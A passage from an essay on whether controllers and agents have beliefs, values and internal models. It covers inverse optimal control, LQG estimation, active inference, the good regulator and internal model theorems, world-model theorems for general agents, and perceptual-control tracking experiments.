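A gain of 1.5 works, but no fish that disliked both displacement and effort would use it, because a gain of 2 gives less of both. At 1.5 the fish is slower, so it spends longer fighting the current. In the formula, 1.5 is the best gain only if q is negative, which would reward the fish for being away from the rock. From 2 upwards, each increase in gain reduces displacement but takes more effort, so there is a sensible cost function that the rule minimises.

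Kalman proved a general version for linear systems with one control, constant coefficients and a state the controller can measure. A stable rule minimises a quadratic cost exactly when a quantity called the return difference has a size of at least 1 at every frequency. This means feedback never makes the loop more sensitive to variations in its own parts. With a gain of 1.5, the fish's return difference falls to 0.5 for slow changes.

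With a single variable, such as the fish's position, a rule that opposes the error can fail this condition only if the system runs away when left alone. If a is zero or negative, q is positive for every positive gain, so a proportional thermostat in a room that loses heat always minimises some cost function. The fish in the earlier exercise, which had a gain of 4 in a current of constant speed, also minimises one. Its q is 16r, so a metre of displacement is as bad as 4 units of effort.

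A wider choice of costs removes even this condition. *Optimality of linear control systems* (Kreindler and Jameson, 1972) showed that every linear system with a fixed feedback rule minimises some quadratic cost if the cost may include the product of state and control. It extended the result to controllers with internal memory by also allowing the cost to include the control's rate of change. For the fish, one such cost is (u + gx)², which is zero when the fish follows its rule and positive when it doesn't, even if the rule lets the current sweep the fish away. This is Tyler's universal utility function in another form, and it has the same defect that one must know the rule to write down the cost. Kalman's narrower question is more informative because some rules fail his condition.

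### How much of a cost behaviour reveals

The formula determines only the ratio q/r. If q and r were both a thousand times larger, the fish would swim in exactly the same way. An observer can therefore learn how much effort the fish will use to get closer to the rock, but not whether it cares a great deal about both distance and effort or hardly at all. Ramsey's measurement of utility has the same limitation, since the choice of scale was arbitrary.

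With more variables, a feedback rule may not determine even the ratios between the weights in the objective. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studies controllers that plan several steps, take the first and then plan again. A linear rule for n state variables and m controls contains only m × n numbers, so it can determine at most that many unknown weights. Consider a block that one force brings to rest at a target. Its rule has two gains, one for position and one for speed, but the objective can have three weights besides the one on effort: for position, for speed and for the product of the two. Within limits, changing the weight on the product does not change the best rule. Twice the product is the rate at which squared position changes, so the product's total over time depends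 only on where the block started.

The missing information often doesn't matter for prediction. Jin and colleagues prove that every cost function that fits the observed actions implies the same action in any state on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the observed states. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) likewise accepts a wrong cost function for predicting behaviour if it gives the right gain. Deadlines can help an observer find the true cost function, because the best gain then changes as time runs out and each change is further evidence. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, give conditions under which the whole course of the gain determines all the weights in the cost function, including the weight on missing the target at the end.

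An observer who says that an organism "values" being near a rock at 3 units per unit of effort may be restating a fact about its feedback rule. The statement means more than that only if the rate stays the same when the rule changes.

### Estimate, then act

So far the fish has known exactly where it is. Suppose instead that the water jolts it at random and its view of the rock is blurred. If the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian (the bell-shaped kind) and the cost is quadratic, the best controller has two parts:

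dx̂/dt = ax̂ + bu + K(y − x̂)

u = −gx̂

Here y is what the fish sees and x̂ (x-hat) is its estimate of its position. The first line, called a Kalman filter, shifts the estimate by as much as the current and the fish's own effort should have moved the fish. It then corrects the estimate by a fraction K of the difference between what the fish sees and what it expected to see. The second line applies the earlier rule, with the same gain, to the estimate. Engineers call the combination LQG, for linear, quadratic and Gaussian, and the separation principle is the result that shows it is optimal.

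This isn't obviously optimal, because the best guess about a position need not be the best thing to act on. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) criticises early treatments for either taking inadmissible shortcuts or becoming very technical. The crucial step, identified in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), is that the known effect of the fish's effort appears in both its true position and its estimated position, so it cancels from the difference between them. Nothing the fish does can therefore make its estimate better or worse. The expected value of x² is x̂² plus the variance of the estimation error, and since the fish can't change that variance, it may as well act as if the estimate were true.

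With a and b at 1, the two gains are

g = 1 + √(1 + q/r)

K = 1 + √(1 + w/v)

where w is the strength of the jolts and v that of the blur. The resemblance is an instance of a duality between estimation and control that Kalman and Richard Bucy discovered, and which *Duality Between Estimation and Control* (1972) extends to systems with delays. If q/r and w/v are both 3, both gains are 3. If mud then clouds the water and w/v falls to 1.25, K falls to 2.5 and g stays at 3. If the fish becomes tired and effort costs more, g falls and K stays the same.

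This looks very much like belief plus value. The estimate represents where the fish is, changes with evidence and can be wrong. The penalty weights affect only how the fish acts on that estimate. But the gain g doesn't represent value alone, because it also depends on a and b. If the fish learned that the current was gentler, it would need a new g as well as a new filter.

Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan's 2002 theory of optimal feedback control applies this scheme to human movement. On this theory, the brain estimates the state of the body from the senses and from copies of its own motor commands, then corrects the estimated errors with gains that suit the task. Because only errors that affect the task count against a movement, people should leave other variations uncorrected. For instance, someone who may touch a line at any point should correct errors in her hand's distance from the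 line, but not in its position along the line.

### Where the separation fails

The neat division depends on the quadratic cost. Suppose a waterfall begins half a metre downstream of the rock, and the fish's best estimate puts it at the rock, give or take half a metre. The fish should swim upstream to be safe, even though its estimate puts it where it wants to be. The best action now depends on the fish's uncertainty as well as its best estimate.

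Separation also fails when an action changes what the agent can find out, as when a person switches on a light. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) and *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) analyse systems in which the control input affects the quality of the measurement. A controller that estimates and then acts never chooses an input in order to improve the measurement. The 2026 work describes a case in which this controller applies no input and so does no better than a plan made in advance without feedback. In other cases, its action is locally the worst one available.

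Finally, the filter's model must include all the forces at work. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, simulated a block that had to stop at a target on a frictionless surface. An LQG controller brought it to rest there from five random starting points. When they added a steady push that was missing from the controller's model, the controller's estimates went wrong and the block moved away from the target. The controller still slowed the block but could not bring it back.

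Their alternative controller returned the block to the target despite the push. Its output was equivalent to that of a PID controller, which includes the stored error that removed the fish's offset in the earlier exercise. The simulation shows that a controller with a detailed but wrong model can do worse than one that just accumulates its error. It isn't evidence against estimation in general, because an engineer could also have repaired the LQG controller by having it estimate the unknown push.

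### Two probabilities instead of a utility

Even behaviour that fits expected utility perfectly may be divisible into beliefs and values in more than one way. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about decision theory, asked in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* why our preferences divide into beliefs and values at all. The question matters because we think we can correct someone's beliefs for her but are much more reluctant to correct her values.

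Dai was responding to Vladimir Nesov, who had shown in *Bayesian utility* that a second probability function can replace the utility function. Give every outcome x a probability p(x) and a positive utility u(x), and scale the utilities so that p(x) × u(x) adds up to 1. Call this product q(x) (it has nothing to do with the price of displacement). Since q is never negative and adds up to 1, it is a probability function too, and the expected utility of an act A is

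EU(A) = Q(A) / P(A)

where P(A) and Q(A) are the totals of p and q over the outcomes in which she does A. We can then mix the two functions without changing which act comes out ahead.

The woman with the umbrella thought rain 40% likely. The method also needs probabilities for her acts, so I assume she is equally likely to take the umbrella or leave it. I average p and q to get a new probability function. I leave q unchanged and divide it by the new probability, then convert the result back to the old scale to get the new utility.

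| Outcome | Old probability | Old utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes it, rain | 20% | 6 | 19% | 6.3 |
| Takes it, no rain | 30% | 8 | 33% | 7.2 |
| Leaves it, rain | 20% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Leaves it, no rain | 30% | 10 | 38% | 8.0 |

Taking the umbrella had an expected utility of 7.2, against 6 for leaving it. The values are now 6.9 and 6.3, so she still takes it. But her credence in rain is now 37% if she takes the umbrella and 21% if she leaves it. On the new description, carrying an umbrella bothers her less, relative to getting soaked, than it did before, and she thinks that leaving it at home is a sign of good weather.

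Abram Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* gives a similar example with two paths, in which a change of description makes going left evidence that the right-hand path is better. Demski traces the result to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, whose version of decision theory ranks events, including the agent's own acts, instead of arbitrary gambles. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* explains that Bolker's theorem leaves the probabilities partly undetermined unless one adds something, such as unbounded utilities or direct judgements about which of two events is more likely. Savage's axioms do determine them, but only by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever else happens, which Demski regards as cheating.

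A person's choices limit which combinations of probabilities and utilities can explain them, but don't single out one combination. Nesov points out that if three outcomes are equally likely and someone prefers a to b, she must also prefer "a or c" to "b or c". If she doesn't, no utility function combined with those probabilities can reproduce her preferences.

Dai suggested two reasons for the usual split. With one probability function instead of two, new evidence requires half as much updating. And if people put as many of their differences as possible into their utilities, they can share what they know. For example, two friends who hear the same forecast can both have a credence of 40% in rain, although one hates getting wet and the other doesn't mind. If their credences were mixed with their utilities, each friend's credence would include some of her own tastes, and she couldn't pass it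 on to the other. The usual credences can also be checked against how often it rains. These are good reasons to prefer the usual split, but they depend on more than a person's choices.

One of Dai's readers applied the puzzle to a dog that is poked with a hot poker when it barks. If the dog then barks less, it may have learned that barking brings pain, or the connections that lead to barking may have weakened, which is neither clearly a belief nor clearly a value. The dog's behaviour should differ between the two cases if it sees someone throw the poker away, since only the belief gives it a reason to start barking again at once.

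### A reach as a prediction that comes true

Active inference goes further than Nesov and treats what an agent wants as something it expects. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the theory with colleagues including Thomas Parr and Giovanni Pezzulo. The theory represents beliefs as probabilities but has no separate utility function. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* calls the substitute for a utility function a preference prior, a probability distribution over the states the agent would prefer to be in.

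Suppose the fish "expects" to be at the rock, with a bell-shaped distribution whose standard deviation is s. The negative logarithm of that distribution is x²/(2s²) plus a constant, which is a quadratic cost with q = 1/(2s²). A standard deviation of half a metre gives a cost of 2x², and a smaller standard deviation gives a higher cost. A distribution with two peaks can also represent a preference that a single reference cannot, such as liking the front row or the back row of a cinema but nothing between.

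Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, describe how the theory explains movement. When a woman reaches for a cup, it works like this:

1. Her brain selects a plan made of short stretches of movement.
2. Her motor cortex predicts what her muscles would report about their length and speed if her arm were already moving in that way.
3. The prediction travels down to her spinal cord, where it meets the actual reports. Inhibitory and excitatory inputs to the motor neurons cancel if the two match.
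4. Any difference makes the motor neurons contract the muscle until the reports agree with the prediction.
5. The prediction moves on, and the arm follows it to the cup.

If her elbow is at 90 degrees and her brain predicts 95, the reflex straightens the arm by 5 degrees. The prediction was false at first, and the movement made it true. An ordinary belief that her elbow was at 95 degrees ought to be revised on evidence that it was at 90. The prediction works like the shopper's list, not the detective's record, and Parr and colleagues themselves say that such predictions serve as set points.

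Baltieri and Buckley's simulation of a block is a starker example of the same point. Their second controller used active inference, and its model included an imaginary spring that pulled the block to the target and an imaginary damper that slowed it down. The block reached the target even though the controller's estimates of its position and speed were very inaccurate. Baltieri and Buckley observe that an agent whose estimates matched its observations would have no errors to act on and would only mirror its surroundings. Whether an error changes the estimate or moves the body depends on how much weight, or precision, the agent gives to each source of information. The imaginary spring can be called a belief, but it is there because of what it makes the block do, so it serves as a reference.

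Medical evidence also fits both vocabularies. Reflexes become exaggerated after damage to pathways from the brain, and Parr and colleagues attribute this to too much precision at the spinal cord. Precision multiplies the error there, so a control theorist can call it gain and explain the same reflexes without mentioning confidence.

The theory adds more in its account of planning. An agent predicts the results of possible actions and scores them by how well they match its preferences and how much they would reveal. It can therefore switch on a light before crossing a dark room, which an LQG controller never has a reason to do. Expected utility theory can also value information that might change a choice, so the theory has an advantage over separating estimation from control, but not over utilities.

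### Anticipation, real and apparent

Parr and colleagues consider active inference largely compatible with PCT, but they think the two differ in the signal that behaviour controls. In PCT, a perception is a transformation of sensory input, while in active inference it is a belief that combines sensory input with prior expectations.

In this theory, a "prediction" can be about the present, as the predictions of signals from the muscles are. But nerve signals take time to arrive, so according to the theory, the nervous system also represents speeds, accelerations and higher rates of change, and uses them to project a short way ahead. Suppose a signal that took a tenth of a second to arrive puts a hand 20 centimetres from its starting point, moving at 50 centimetres a second and accelerating at 100 centimetres a second every second. The hand is now at about 20 + 5 + 0.5 = 25.5 centimetres. PCT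 includes memory and imagination for planning, but does not use this kind of forecast in ordinary action.

In a 2025 paper on what they called the prediction illusion, Mansell and colleagues replied that plain control can produce behaviour that looks predictive to an observer. For example, a driver with a reference gap of 30 metres might control a signal equal to the gap plus its rate of change multiplied by two seconds. If the gap is 30 metres and shrinking by 5 metres a second, the signal is 30 − 10 = 20 metres, so she brakes although the gap is exactly right. A passenger would think she had foreseen that the gap would soon be too small.

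PCT's defenders are right that nothing in this loop needs to represent the other car or the future. But 20 metres is also what the gap will be in two seconds if nothing changes. We can call this sum a perception of the gap and its rate of change, or we can call it a forecast, so up to this point the two theories differ only in notation. The difference becomes more than notation when she sees a traffic light turn red beyond the car in front. The gap isn't shrinking yet, so its rate of change gives her no reason to brake. If she brakes at once, she is using something that connects the light to what the other driver will do. To explain this, PCT would have to add a perception that already contained that connection.

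*Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) provides evidence that onlookers read too much into controlled behaviour. Participants had to work out what someone was trying to do in the rubber-band task, where the person's only aim was to control the position of the knot. Most failed, inferring goals that didn't exist, such as "tracing out two kangaroos boxing", from the hand movements that opposed the disturbances. These were mistakes about intentions, not prediction, but they bear on every translation that infers a purpose from movements. A cost function for drawing kangaroos could fit every movement of the hand, yet it would fail to predict the movements once the experimenter pulled the bands in a different pattern.

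### Whether a translation explains anything

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes having a model from being one. An observer can describe Watt's governor as making inferences about the engine, but the governor is at most a model from the observer's point of view. The paper proposes that we may credit a system with having a model if doing so leads to testable predictions we would not otherwise have made. The same test works for crediting a system with costs and preferences.

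The cost (u + gx)² fails this test because it contains nothing but the rule, and so does the mixed description of the woman with the umbrella, which was built to agree with the original about every choice. An ordinary cost can pass. Suppose we watch the sheltering fish, find that its gain is 3, and work out that q/r is 3. The fish then moves to a pool where the current no longer gets stronger downstream, so a is 0. The best gain, which in general is a/b + √((a/b)² + q/r), is now √3, or about 1.7, whereas a fish that is just following its old rule will still have a gain of 3.

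A fish that settled at a gain of 1.7 would give us reason to say it had been trading displacement against effort all along. This would not prove that the fish calculates, because many small adjustments could have produced the same gain. Powers could say that reorganisation had changed the loop. But to predict 1.7 in particular, he would have to specify how much displacement the fish will put up with to save a given amount of effort, which is the ratio q/r.

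## Whether good control requires an internal model

A fish that settles on the best gain for its pool acts as though it knew how the current changes downstream. Since 1970, several theorems have seemed to show that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls, and so must know something of this kind. Kennaway would be wrong if these theorems applied to thermostats, but they define "model" in different ways, and each depends on particular assumptions.

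### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to show that regulating a system well requires making a model of it. They concluded that a brain can regulate successfully and efficiently only if it learns by forming models of its surroundings.

In their theorem, the system is in one of several states, the regulator makes a response, and the two together determine the outcome. Suppose the weather alone would leave a room at 10, 20 or 30 °C, and the regulator can warm the room by 10 degrees, cool it by 10 degrees or do nothing:

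| Weather | Warm | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 20 °C | 10 °C | 0 °C |
| Mild day | 30 °C | 20 °C | 10 °C |
| Heatwave | 40 °C | 30 °C | 20 °C |

Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful if the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how varied they are, is as low as possible. If the three kinds of weather are equally common, a regulator that does nothing produces three temperatures equally often, for an entropy of about 1.58 bits. A regulator that warms the room in frost, cools it in a heatwave and otherwise does nothing always produces 20 °C, so the entropy is zero.

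Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest regulator that minimises the entropy of outcomes makes one fixed response to each state of the system. If a regulator sometimes warmed the room in frost and sometimes did nothing, the outcomes would vary. It could reduce their entropy by always making whichever response led to the outcome that was already more common. The best regulator can therefore vary its response to frost only if the outcome stays the same, as when it chooses between equally powerful gas and electric heaters. Choosing between them at random is an unnecessary complication, so the simplest regulator always uses the same one. Conant and Ashby call a regulator with one response for each state a model of the system.

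"Model" here means only a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's responses. The instruction "warm in frost, cool in a heatwave" is such a mapping, and it involves no prediction. Thobani imagines a golf course where the ground slopes so that every putt rolls into the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees gives the same response wherever the hole is, and that constant mapping counts as a model of the hole's position. Low entropy in the outcome doesn't guarantee success either, since a heater that held the room at a steady 45 °C would also reduce the entropy of the room's temperature to zero.

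A proportional thermostat never senses the weather, but its heating is a function of the weather, so it meets this definition of a model. The theorem doesn't require this, because it covers only optimal regulation and the thermostat still lets the room's temperature vary slightly.

Conant and Ashby thought that control by error was a primitive method because something has to go wrong before the controller acts. They gave the example of a cow in a stream of icy air. Its blood warms without first cooling, because the nervous system has already sensed the cold at the skin. The example shows the advantage of sensing a disturbance directly, but a fixed reflex from the skin to the muscles could produce the same result without any signals that relate to each other as the air and the blood do.

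### Two repairs

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) objects that the theorem's proof gives the regulator the system's state directly, so a regulator that just copied that state into its output would count as a model. He changes the theorem so that the regulator has only evidence about the state. The simplest regulator that maximises expected utility is then equivalent to one that works out the probability of each state from the evidence and responds to those probabilities, but it need not perform this calculation itself.

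Wentworth's stronger result concerns a regulator that gets its information in two stages. It stores some of the information from the first stage, and the second stage specifies which problem it has to solve. Suppose a woman can look at a barometer at breakfast but not again, and her only decision at noon will be whether to take an umbrella. With the utilities from the first umbrella example, she should take it when the chance of rain is above 25%, so all she needs to remember is whether to take it.

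If someone may also offer her a bet on rain, at odds she won't know until noon, she needs to remember the probability of rain itself to choose well whatever the odds. She should take the umbrella whether the chance of rain is 40% or 60%, but a ticket that costs 50p and pays £1 if it rains is a good bet only at 60%.

Wentworth proves that what the regulator stores must correspond exactly to the probabilities if four conditions hold. The regulator must choose optimally, carry information from one time to another, and store as little as it can. The problems it could face must also be varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities would lead to different choices in at least one problem.

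This is much closer to a belief than Conant and Ashby's mapping is. A thermostat doesn't meet the conditions, because it acts on each reading at once and always has the same problem to solve. The requirement to store as little as possible is demanding for animals too. A woman who remembered the barometer's exact reading might be storing more than she needed, and could wait until noon to work out how likely rain was.

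Virgo and colleagues drop the requirement that the regulator be optimal. They call a regulator good if, from at least some starting conditions, it and its surroundings stay within an acceptable range forever. An observer attributes a belief to each of the regulator's internal states, where a belief is a set of ways the world might be. These beliefs must change in response to the regulator's actions and sensor readings as a consistent reasoner's would, although the reasoner may forget things. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having such beliefs and acting on them to meet its goal.

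A thermostat qualifies. If it keeps a room between 20 and 21 °C, an observer can say that it believes the temperature is in that range, whether the heater is on or off. Even a doorstop qualifies, although it has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that such models are trivial, and contrast them with the beliefs of a detective, which change with each clue. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they do not think their theorem gives designers a reason to start by building a model.

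### Disturbances the controller must reproduce

In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) proved that a linear controller needs feedback from the controlled variable and a model, inside the feedback loop, of the process that generates the disturbance. Without both, it cannot remove an error completely and keep doing so if the system's properties change slightly. If the reference moves, the controller also needs a model of that movement.

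When the error is zero, the controller has no external signal to act on, but it must still produce exactly the output that cancels the disturbance. It must therefore be able to generate that output itself.

The fish that stored its error could do this in a steady current. When the error is zero, the fish's stored term z obeys dz/dt = 0. Every constant satisfies this equation, so the stored term is the required model of a constant disturbance.

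Suppose the current instead surges back and forth in a sine wave, reaching 1 metre a second in each direction and repeating every 6.3 seconds. With the earlier settings, the fish now swings 50 centimetres to either side of the rock. It would do slightly better without the stored term, swinging 45 centimetres. To stay at the rock, it could store two quantities, z and w:

o = c × (r − p) + z

dz/dt = w + a × (r − p)

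dw/dt = −ω² × z

Here ω, which is 2π divided by the period of the surges, is about 1. When the error is zero, z rises and falls by itself with the same period as the current. A fish with this controller would swing by only about 5 centimetres after ten seconds and half a centimetre after twenty. Its errors would set the size and timing of the wave in z, but the period has to be built into the controller. If the surges started coming every 5.2 seconds, the fish would again swing about 40 centimetres each way.

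This controller contains a model by Kennaway's definition, because z and w relate to each other as the current and its rate of change do. The fish could lose sight of the rock for a while and keep cancelling the surges, as long as the surges kept the same rhythm. It would still have no model of the rock or of its own fins.

The principle applies only if the error must fall to zero. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, notes that a high gain is enough to make the error small. With ten times the original gain, no stored terms and fast enough reactions, the fish would swing by only 5 centimetres. An ordinary proportional thermostat leaves a small error, so it doesn't need an internal model. A thermostat that stores its error has a model of constant disturbances, in effect treating a draught as though it will continue.

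Wonham also proves a version of the principle for systems that need not be linear. If regulation eventually becomes perfect, only errors affect the controller from outside, and the controller's behaviour reveals the state of the outside process, then the controller contains a faithful copy of that process. A reader of the explanatory post *The Internal Model Principle* suggested that this theorem assumes its conclusion. The post's author largely agreed, but said that the interesting claim is that these assumptions hold for real controllers.

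Thobani argues that Wonham's definition of a model is still too broad. One counterexample is a rock on a beach. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, and a low one drags it down to the seabed. If the waves then alternate regularly between high and low, anyone who knows the rock's position and the time can work out the height of the latest wave. The rock's radioactive decay can serve as the clock. With a suitable grouping of its states, the rock therefore meets the definition, although it does nothing with this "model". Thobani proposes that a real model must make predictions that the controller can use. The rock fails this test, but the fish with two stored quantities seems to pass, because its stored wave supplies the effort it needs.

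### Many goals and longer ones

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must know to achieve a wide range of goals. They focus on artificial agents, but their theorem also covers natural ones. They model the environment as a finite set of states, where each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

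Their proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot will push a sticky door ten times, and each push has a 70% chance of opening it. The robot first presses a red or a blue button. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. When r is 6, red has a 35% chance of success, so a capable robot presses blue. When r is 7, red's chance rises to 62%, so the robot presses red. An observer who sees this switch can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten, without pushing the door or looking inside the robot.

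If P is the true probability of a result, and the agent is at least (1 − δ) times as likely to succeed as the best possible agent at every goal up to depth n, the observer's error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an event has a probability of one half and an agent is at least 90% as successful as the best possible agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for goals of depth 101. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. These agents violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals, but the models recovered from their behaviour still became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals.

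When an agent must reach its goal in the next step, however, Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent's choices put no useful limit on any of the probabilities. A thermostat is close to this case. Its dial can set many goals, but each is a single temperature, and one rule works for all of them. It can't compare the chances of two long sequences, so the theorem doesn't imply that it has a model.

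Unlike Savage, Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent, not that its preferences are consistent. Savage's theorem yields whatever beliefs fit a person's choices, true or false, whereas theirs recovers facts about the world. But they acknowledge that they haven't shown the agent uses the model to plan. A robot with a printed list of which button to press for each value of r would pass their test. Whoever wrote the list would have needed to know about the door, just as the thermostat's designer needed to know about heating.

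Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't fully observe the world. Even an agent to which every state looks the same must know the probabilities, because the goals concern the real state of the world, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, it need not know the underlying world to perform as well as possible.

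This helps Powers, whose loops have references only for perceptions. But Goyal and Yadav prove a related result in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. If an agent can restart repeatedly and is optimal at a rich enough class of goals, its behaviour must encode a predictive model of what it will observe. An agent might therefore need a model of how its perceptions follow from its actions, even if it needs no model of what lies behind those perceptions.

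An agent also does not have to know everything equally well. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) examines goals whose best chance of success depends on only one of the probabilities, to find out which parts of the world an agent must model accurately. For example, a driver who is good at choosing between two bridges may know a lot about their queues and very little about the rest of the town.

### Selecting and steering

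A distant goal does not by itself require a model. In these theorems the agent has unlimited time, so it could wander at random until it had visited a kitchen, a shed and an attic in that order. A set of control loops that each homed in on one place would be quicker and would still need no map. The proofs of Richens and Cifuentes depend on goals that require the agent to choose the alternative more likely to succeed.

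*Selection vs Control* (Demski 2019) makes a distinction that helps explain why this matters. In selection, a process can produce an option, evaluate it and try another, and only the final choice counts. Someone who tries ten keys in a lock is selecting. In control, every action has consequences and only one course of events happens. A heat-seeking missile can't fly along three paths and keep the best one.

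A chess program is a controller that contains a search. It can't take back a move in a real game, but it chooses each move by examining many possible continuations. Demski observes that such a controller would typically have a model of its environment, because the search has to evaluate actions that the controller hasn't taken. A guided missile may use a simple model to track its target, but it can steer by a formula without comparing plans.

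Demski admits that the distinction isn't sharp. A gambler who tries several slot machines to find the best one is gathering information, as in selection, but wins or loses real money on every attempt. The distinction still suggests when an agent can do without a model. If errors appear quickly and the agent can correct them before they do much harm, it can steer by feedback. If it can safely try its options in the world, it can select among them, as Powers's reorganisation does. The driver whose usual road has closed can't do either, because she will know how good the hill lane is only after committing to it. She therefore needs a model or a stored rule.

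Kennaway's claim therefore holds for many goals, including some distant ones. It becomes hard to maintain when an agent must choose well among many untried alternatives, because the number of rules the agent would need grows quickly. With ten places to visit, there are 720 ordered trips to three of them, and 258,840 pairs of such trips. To pick the quicker trip from any pair, a driver could memorise an answer for each pair, or she could learn the 45 travel times between the places and add up those in each trip.

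Both methods would give the same choices, and an observer could recover much the same information from either. But if roadworks slowed one stretch of road, the driver who knew the travel times would have to change only one number, while the driver who had memorised the answers would keep making mistakes until she had corrected every pair that the roadworks affected.

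## Evidence from tracking, catching and interception

Tracking, the task of keeping a cursor on a moving target, supplies most of the experimental evidence for PCT. It is close to ideal for a feedback loop because the error is always visible, each correction takes effect at once, and a small mistake does little harm. Simple feedback rules also reproduce much of what people do when they catch a ball or walk to meet a moving object, although these tasks seem to need more foresight because success depends on where things will be a few seconds later. Researchers disagree about whether people use these rules.

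### Three models of one person

Bourbon and Powers (1993), in *Models and their worlds*, gave a person a handle that moved a cursor up and down a screen. The task was to keep the cursor level with a target, a pair of bars on either side of its path. There were three conditions:

1. The target moved up and down at a constant speed, taking 2.8 seconds each way. The person practised until the average error over a minute was at most 3% of the total movement.
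2. The target often changed speed when it turned, and took 1.4, 2.8 or 5.6 seconds each way.
3. The target moved irregularly again, and the computer also added a smooth random disturbance to the cursor's position, so that the cursor wandered even if the handle stayed still.

The person did the second and third conditions once each, for a minute, without practice. A few minutes beforehand, Bourbon and Powers ran three models under the same conditions and recorded their predictions. They had set every parameter in the models from the first condition and did not change them afterwards.

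The stimulus-response model made the handle's position depend only on the target's. A regression on the first condition gave

handle = 0.89 × target − 0.8

The "cognitive" model learned a plan in the first condition and then repeated it, moving the handle up for 2.8 seconds and down for 2.8 seconds whatever the target did. The control model was a loop whose perception was the cursor's height above the target:

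rate of handle movement = k × (reference − perception)

The loop had two adjustable numbers, k and the reference. The best value of k was 8.64 per second. The best reference was −1, on a screen 200 units high, because this person tended to keep the cursor slightly below the target. With these settings, the loop trails a steadily moving target by 1/8.64, or about 0.12, seconds, for the same reason that the fish trailed its shoal.

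These were the correlations between each model's handle movements and the person's:

| Condition | Stimulus-response | Cognitive | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular target | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.989 |
| Irregular target | 0.989 | 0.230 | 0.981 |
| Irregular target, disturbed cursor | 0.296 | 0.119 | 0.996 |

The cognitive model failed as soon as the target's timing changed, and the stimulus-response model failed once the person had to do something with the handle other than follow the target. In the third condition, the person's handle movements were almost the exact opposite of the disturbance (correlation −0.992), as in Marken's mouse task.

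The figure of 0.989 for the stimulus-response model looks like a mistake. That model's handle position is the target's position on a different scale, so its correlation with the person's handle should equal the correlation between the target and the person's handle, which the paper gives as 0.966. If 0.966 is correct, the control model did best in all three conditions.

Bourbon and Powers built both rival models themselves and invited critics to supply better ones. The stimulus-response model is a fair version of the idea that the target alone determines the movement. The cognitive model is a much weaker rival, because it uses no input from the screen once it has learned its plan. Few psychologists would expect a person who can see the target slowing down to keep moving at the old speed.

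They answered that a planner that kept checking its plan against its perceptions would be a control system. This is true, but controllers that combine feedback with a Kalman filter and a cost function would then count as control systems too. The experiment is good evidence that people track by feedback. It doesn't test whether the feedback loop includes a model, and such a model could predict little about a randomly changing target.

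### How good the fits are

A correlation of 0.996 is only slightly higher than the baseline. Simply predicting that the handle would mirror the disturbance, as it must under any good controller, would have given 0.992.

The cursor's movements are a stricter test, since they include the person's mistakes. In the third condition, a model that tracked the target perfectly would have correlated at 0.940 with the person's cursor, and the control model correlated at 0.969. Squaring these figures shows that perfect tracking leaves about 12% of the variance in the cursor's position unexplained, while the control model leaves about 6%. The control model therefore accounts for roughly half of what perfect tracking misses, as it does in the other two conditions. That is a respectable result for a model with two numbers that Bourbon and Powers set in advance, but things the model omits, such as the delay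 in a person's nerves, may explain some of the remaining variance.

A critic of PCT on the discussion forum LessWrong argued that good fits like these can be worthless, citing Marken's model of prescription-writing errors. Marken adjusted four speeds in the model to match four error rates, one each for the drug, the dosage, the route and everything else. He could have matched almost any four rates this way, so the close match was no evidence for the model. Marken joined the discussion years later and agreed about the numbers. He said he had only wanted to show how a control system could make errors so rarely.

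The critic was right about the prescriptions, but the objection doesn't apply to tracking. Bourbon and Powers estimated two numbers from 1,800 measurements of each position, then predicted two more runs of the same length without estimating anything else. Measurements a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so 1,800 overstates the amount of evidence. Even so, the control model could have failed in the later conditions, as its rivals did. The critic thought control loops were quite likely in movement, and was asking for an experiment that found one in a purely cognitive task.

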